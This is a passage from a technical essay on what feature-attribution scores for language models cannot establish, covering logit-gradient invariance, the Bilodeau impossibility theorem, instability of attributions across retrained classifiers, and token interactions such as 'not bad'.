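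The results may not carry over to larger models. In Ye and colleagues' tests, gradient-based methods tended to do worse as models grew, while asking the model which example had mattered worked better on larger models. But with 50 or 100 examples in the prompt instead of 10, gradient-based methods held steady or improved on Gemma-2 2B, while the model's own answers became less accurate.

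## What can attributions not establish, even when computed correctly?

Token scores would have limits even if every gradient were exact and every removal test were fair. The most basic limit is that a model's behaviour does not determine its gradients.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Suppose a classifier has one input number $x$ and two classes, with logits $2x$ and $x$. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so subtracting $2x$ from both leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input.

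| | Original model | After adding $-2x$ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | $2x$, gradient 2 | $0$, gradient 0 |
| Second logit | $x$, gradient 1 | $-x$, gradient −1 |
| First minus second | $x$, gradient 1 | $x$, gradient 1 |

A heat map for the first logit would show that $x$ matters in one model and is irrelevant in the other, although the two models make identical predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise the same objection to logits as Lerma and Lucas. They conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own and advise practitioners to avoid it.

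Integrated gradients has the same problem. At $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0, its score for the first logit falls from 6 to 0. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to networks with the same output, and these two have different logits.

The objection does not apply when the target is a probability, a log-probability, the training loss, or the difference between two logits, which contrastive attribution uses. Nor does it apply to a two-class model that computes its probability from a single logit, because the probability then determines the logit. Bastings and colleagues used such models, so their planted-token results are unaffected. When there is an obvious alternative to compare with, the difference between two logits is the better target because, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, noise can easily obscure the tiny loss gradients of confident predictions.

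The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the part that all the logits share. This makes it puzzling that logit gradients so often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class's logit also works as a rough model of what inputs of that class look like, and that the gradient reflects this. To test this, they trained classifiers on small images in ways that made the hidden model fit the data better or worse. With a better fit, the gradients identified unimportant pixels more accurately, though classification accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

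Ranking pixels by the better-fitting classifiers' gradients also worked better for the ordinary classifier than ranking them by its own gradients. A good ranking may therefore reflect the data more than the model being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret did not test text, but if the same is true there, a map for "positive" could highlight words typical of positive reviews, whether or not the classifier uses them to tell the classes apart.

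Someone who controls a model can make its gradients misleading without changing its predictions, so a reassuring heat map is weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source.

### Different behaviour, same scores

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still get the same scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score it would give that feature's function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, an ablation-based method that averages over many combinations of removed features.

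The theorem also requires that the class of models include functions that behave one way near the input and another way between that region and the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

Even when an attribution score satisfies completeness, it does not determine whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. For example, suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, each take one feature, with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. The first is $f(x) = x$, and the second, $g$, equals $2x$ up to $x = 2$ and $6 - x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so completeness forces the score to be 3 for both. But raising $x$ slightly above 3 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

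For a model with many features, we can add up functions like these, one per feature. By linearity, each feature's score then depends only on its own function, and by completeness, that score equals the difference between two values of the function. The full proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has that behaviour and that score.

"No better than random guessing" here describes how well a user who sees only the scores can tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Someone who ignored the scores and answered "raise" at random 70% of the time would be right in 70% of the cases where the output rises and 30% of those where it falls. For any such guesser, the two rates add up to 100%. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class. The theorem concerns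 the worst case, so the average over real models could be much better. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding spurious features and to advising people how to change a decision.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a word is a larger change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that meets neither condition. It learns scores that matter only relative to each other, so adding 10 to every score changes their total and nothing else. If the theorem doesn't apply to a method, that removes one objection to the method but doesn't show that its scores are right.

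Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on it, which they find can beat more complex attribution methods. The developer who suspects "eastwood" would do this by swapping the name in real reviews, which requires only forward passes.

For text generators, even stating the task takes care, because two attributions for the same token can differ and both be correct if they allow different tokens to receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est". If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, "black" receives the most.

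On 120 factual questions, integrated gradients assigned 29% of the attribution for each next token to the model's earlier output and 25% to the question. If a summary contains a false statement, an attribution map that credits the model's earlier output does not establish that the source document played no part.

### Are trained language models the worst case?

The theorem relies on a function $g$ that was not trained, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may give models a structure that makes attributions more useful. Their experiments used tabular and image data, not text. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all models, but neither it nor the experiments show how often attributions mislead on language models.

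*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out what kind of structure would help. It starts with all the functions that could have produced a given prediction, then keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set. A set's complexity is measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

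By this standard, a gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have the required slope at one point and bend away immediately. It becomes informative if the function's slopes and curvature are low. Suppose the slope at the input is 2. If the slope can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, moving one unit raises the output by between 1.75 and 2.25. If it can change by 100 per unit, the output could change by anything from −48 to 52.

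Language models seem to lie between these cases. The errors Zhang and Wang measured for internal components suggest that the curvature is too large to ignore, but not so large that gradients are useless. Madsen and colleagues object that someone who is handed a model may have no way to assess how close to linear it is. This is true of the model as a whole, but the user can still check particular edits by comparing the predicted change with the actual one.

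Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how smooth their models are, or vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. They doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act without this information. Their proofs concern tabular data, where a neighbourhood is easy to define. For text, it is less clear which inputs should count as neighbours, since most points near a word's embedding do not correspond to words.

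In one test on trained text classifiers, integrated gradients could rank tokens worse than a random order. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*) replaced tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changed, for four encoders on four datasets. When they used the L2 norm to reduce integrated gradients to one score per token, the resulting order took fewer replacements than a random order in all 16 cases. When they used a dot product, it took more than a random order in 13 of the 16.

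In the standard formula, summing over dimensions makes the scores complete and linear, while taking the norm breaks both properties. The version closer to the axioms therefore did worse. However, the paper does not specify how it combined the dot product with integrated gradients, so it may not have tested the complete version. The test also measures the effect of replacing tokens, a different task from predicting the effect of small changes.

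### Same training, different explanations

Zafar and colleagues' main experiment tested stability. They trained pairs of classifiers from the same pre-trained encoder, with the same data, architecture and settings. Only the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder differed. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts.

Zafar and colleagues compared the top-scoring quarter of the tokens in texts on which the two classifiers agreed. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five that share four tokens have an overlap of 4/6, or 67%, although 80% of each list is shared. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. In the last column, one of the two classifiers has random, untrained layers on top of the encoder.

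| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For integrated gradients, the overlap between trained classifiers ranged from 35% to 82%. One sentence in the data calls a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both BERT classifiers judged it positive. The six tokens ranked highest by gradient norm included "substance", "rather" and "coloring" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn".

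The last column is more worrying than the differences between trained classifiers, because the gradient norm's top tokens agreed just as well with a classifier that had learned nothing about the task. This must be partly because both classifiers contain a trained encoder, which every gradient passes through on its way to the embeddings. Even so, the 68% agreement isn't evidence that the gradient norm found the words the classifiers had learned to use.

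The disagreement between trained classifiers is harder to interpret because, as in ALTI's seed test, the classifiers may have relied on different words. Zafar and colleagues present the disagreement as a failure of the attribution methods, but they also suggest that redundancy in the texts may be a cause.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a computer-checked theorem. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" nearly always occur together, so that one model relies mainly on the first and an equally accurate model mainly on the second. No ranking that orders the two words can be both faithful and stable, because a faithful ranking puts a different word first for each model, while a stable ranking is the same for both. Averaging the scores over many trained models gives a more stable answer, but the average describes the group and may be wrong about the model in use.

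Training a model to be more robust can also make its scores more consistent across random starts. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the test with attention-based scores and four random starts. The overlap between pairs was 33% to 44% with ordinary training and 41% to 56% with robust training.

Another option is to score whole sentences. *More Than Words* (2021) did this with SHAP on long film reviews, and the top quarter of sentences was identical for two BERT classifiers in 53% of cases. Sentence scores from integrated gradients were also more stable than token scores in most cases. But exact agreement is easier to reach with a few sentences than with dozens of tokens, and a sentence score can't show whether the prediction depended on "eastwood" or "superb".

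An attribution describes one trained model. Retraining a classifier may change its attributions while leaving its accuracy and nearly all of its predictions the same. Attributions from one model are therefore poor evidence about which words matter for the task itself.

### What one score per token leaves out

Consider a classifier's response to "not bad". Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, let $b$ do the same for "bad", and let the "positive" logit be

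$$f = 3nb - 2b$$

The logit is −2 for "bad" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and 1 for "not bad". For "not bad", gradient × input gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 1, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5. The two scores for "bad" have opposite signs, but both are computed correctly. Removing "bad" from "not bad" lowers the logit from 1 to 0. Adding "bad" to a text without "not" also lowers it, and integrated gradients averages over both situations.

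Neither pair of scores shows that "not" reverses "bad". A second model, $h = 1.5n - 0.5b$, gets the same integrated-gradients scores for "not bad", even though it has no interaction between the two words and "not" contributes positively on its own.

| Text | Logit with interaction ($f$) | Logit without interaction ($h$) |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | 1.5 |
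| neither word | 0 | 0 |

A user who sees a high score for "not" can't tell whether the model understands negation or has learned a crude association. A model relying on the crude association would probably misread "not good". The same limit applies whenever a single score can't express how the model used a token. For example, a high score for a number in an arithmetic problem doesn't show whether the model added it or multiplied by it.

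Interactions can be measured separately by taking the logit for both words, subtracting the logit for each word alone, and adding the logit for neither. This gives $1 - 0 - (-2) + 0 = 3$ for the first model and $1 - 1.5 - (-0.5) + 0 = 0$ for the second. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) compares several more elaborate measures for pairs of tokens. For some of them, the number of evaluations doubles with every extra token and exceeds 33 million for a 25-token sentence. Results on small artificial languages differed from those on natural language, so a measure that works in a controlled test may not work on real text.

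Even the simple measure becomes impractical for long prompts, because a prompt of average length in the agent benchmark that Tan and colleagues studied has about 77 million pairs of tokens. Pairs are also not always enough, since the effect of "not all that bad" depends on more than two words.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features and proves that group scores can represent some simple functions that scores for separate features can't. In the example, the group "not bad" would get a single score of 1. That score accurately describes what the phrase contributed, but it would be the same for both models. To find out which model they had, the user would need to run it on "bad" without "not".
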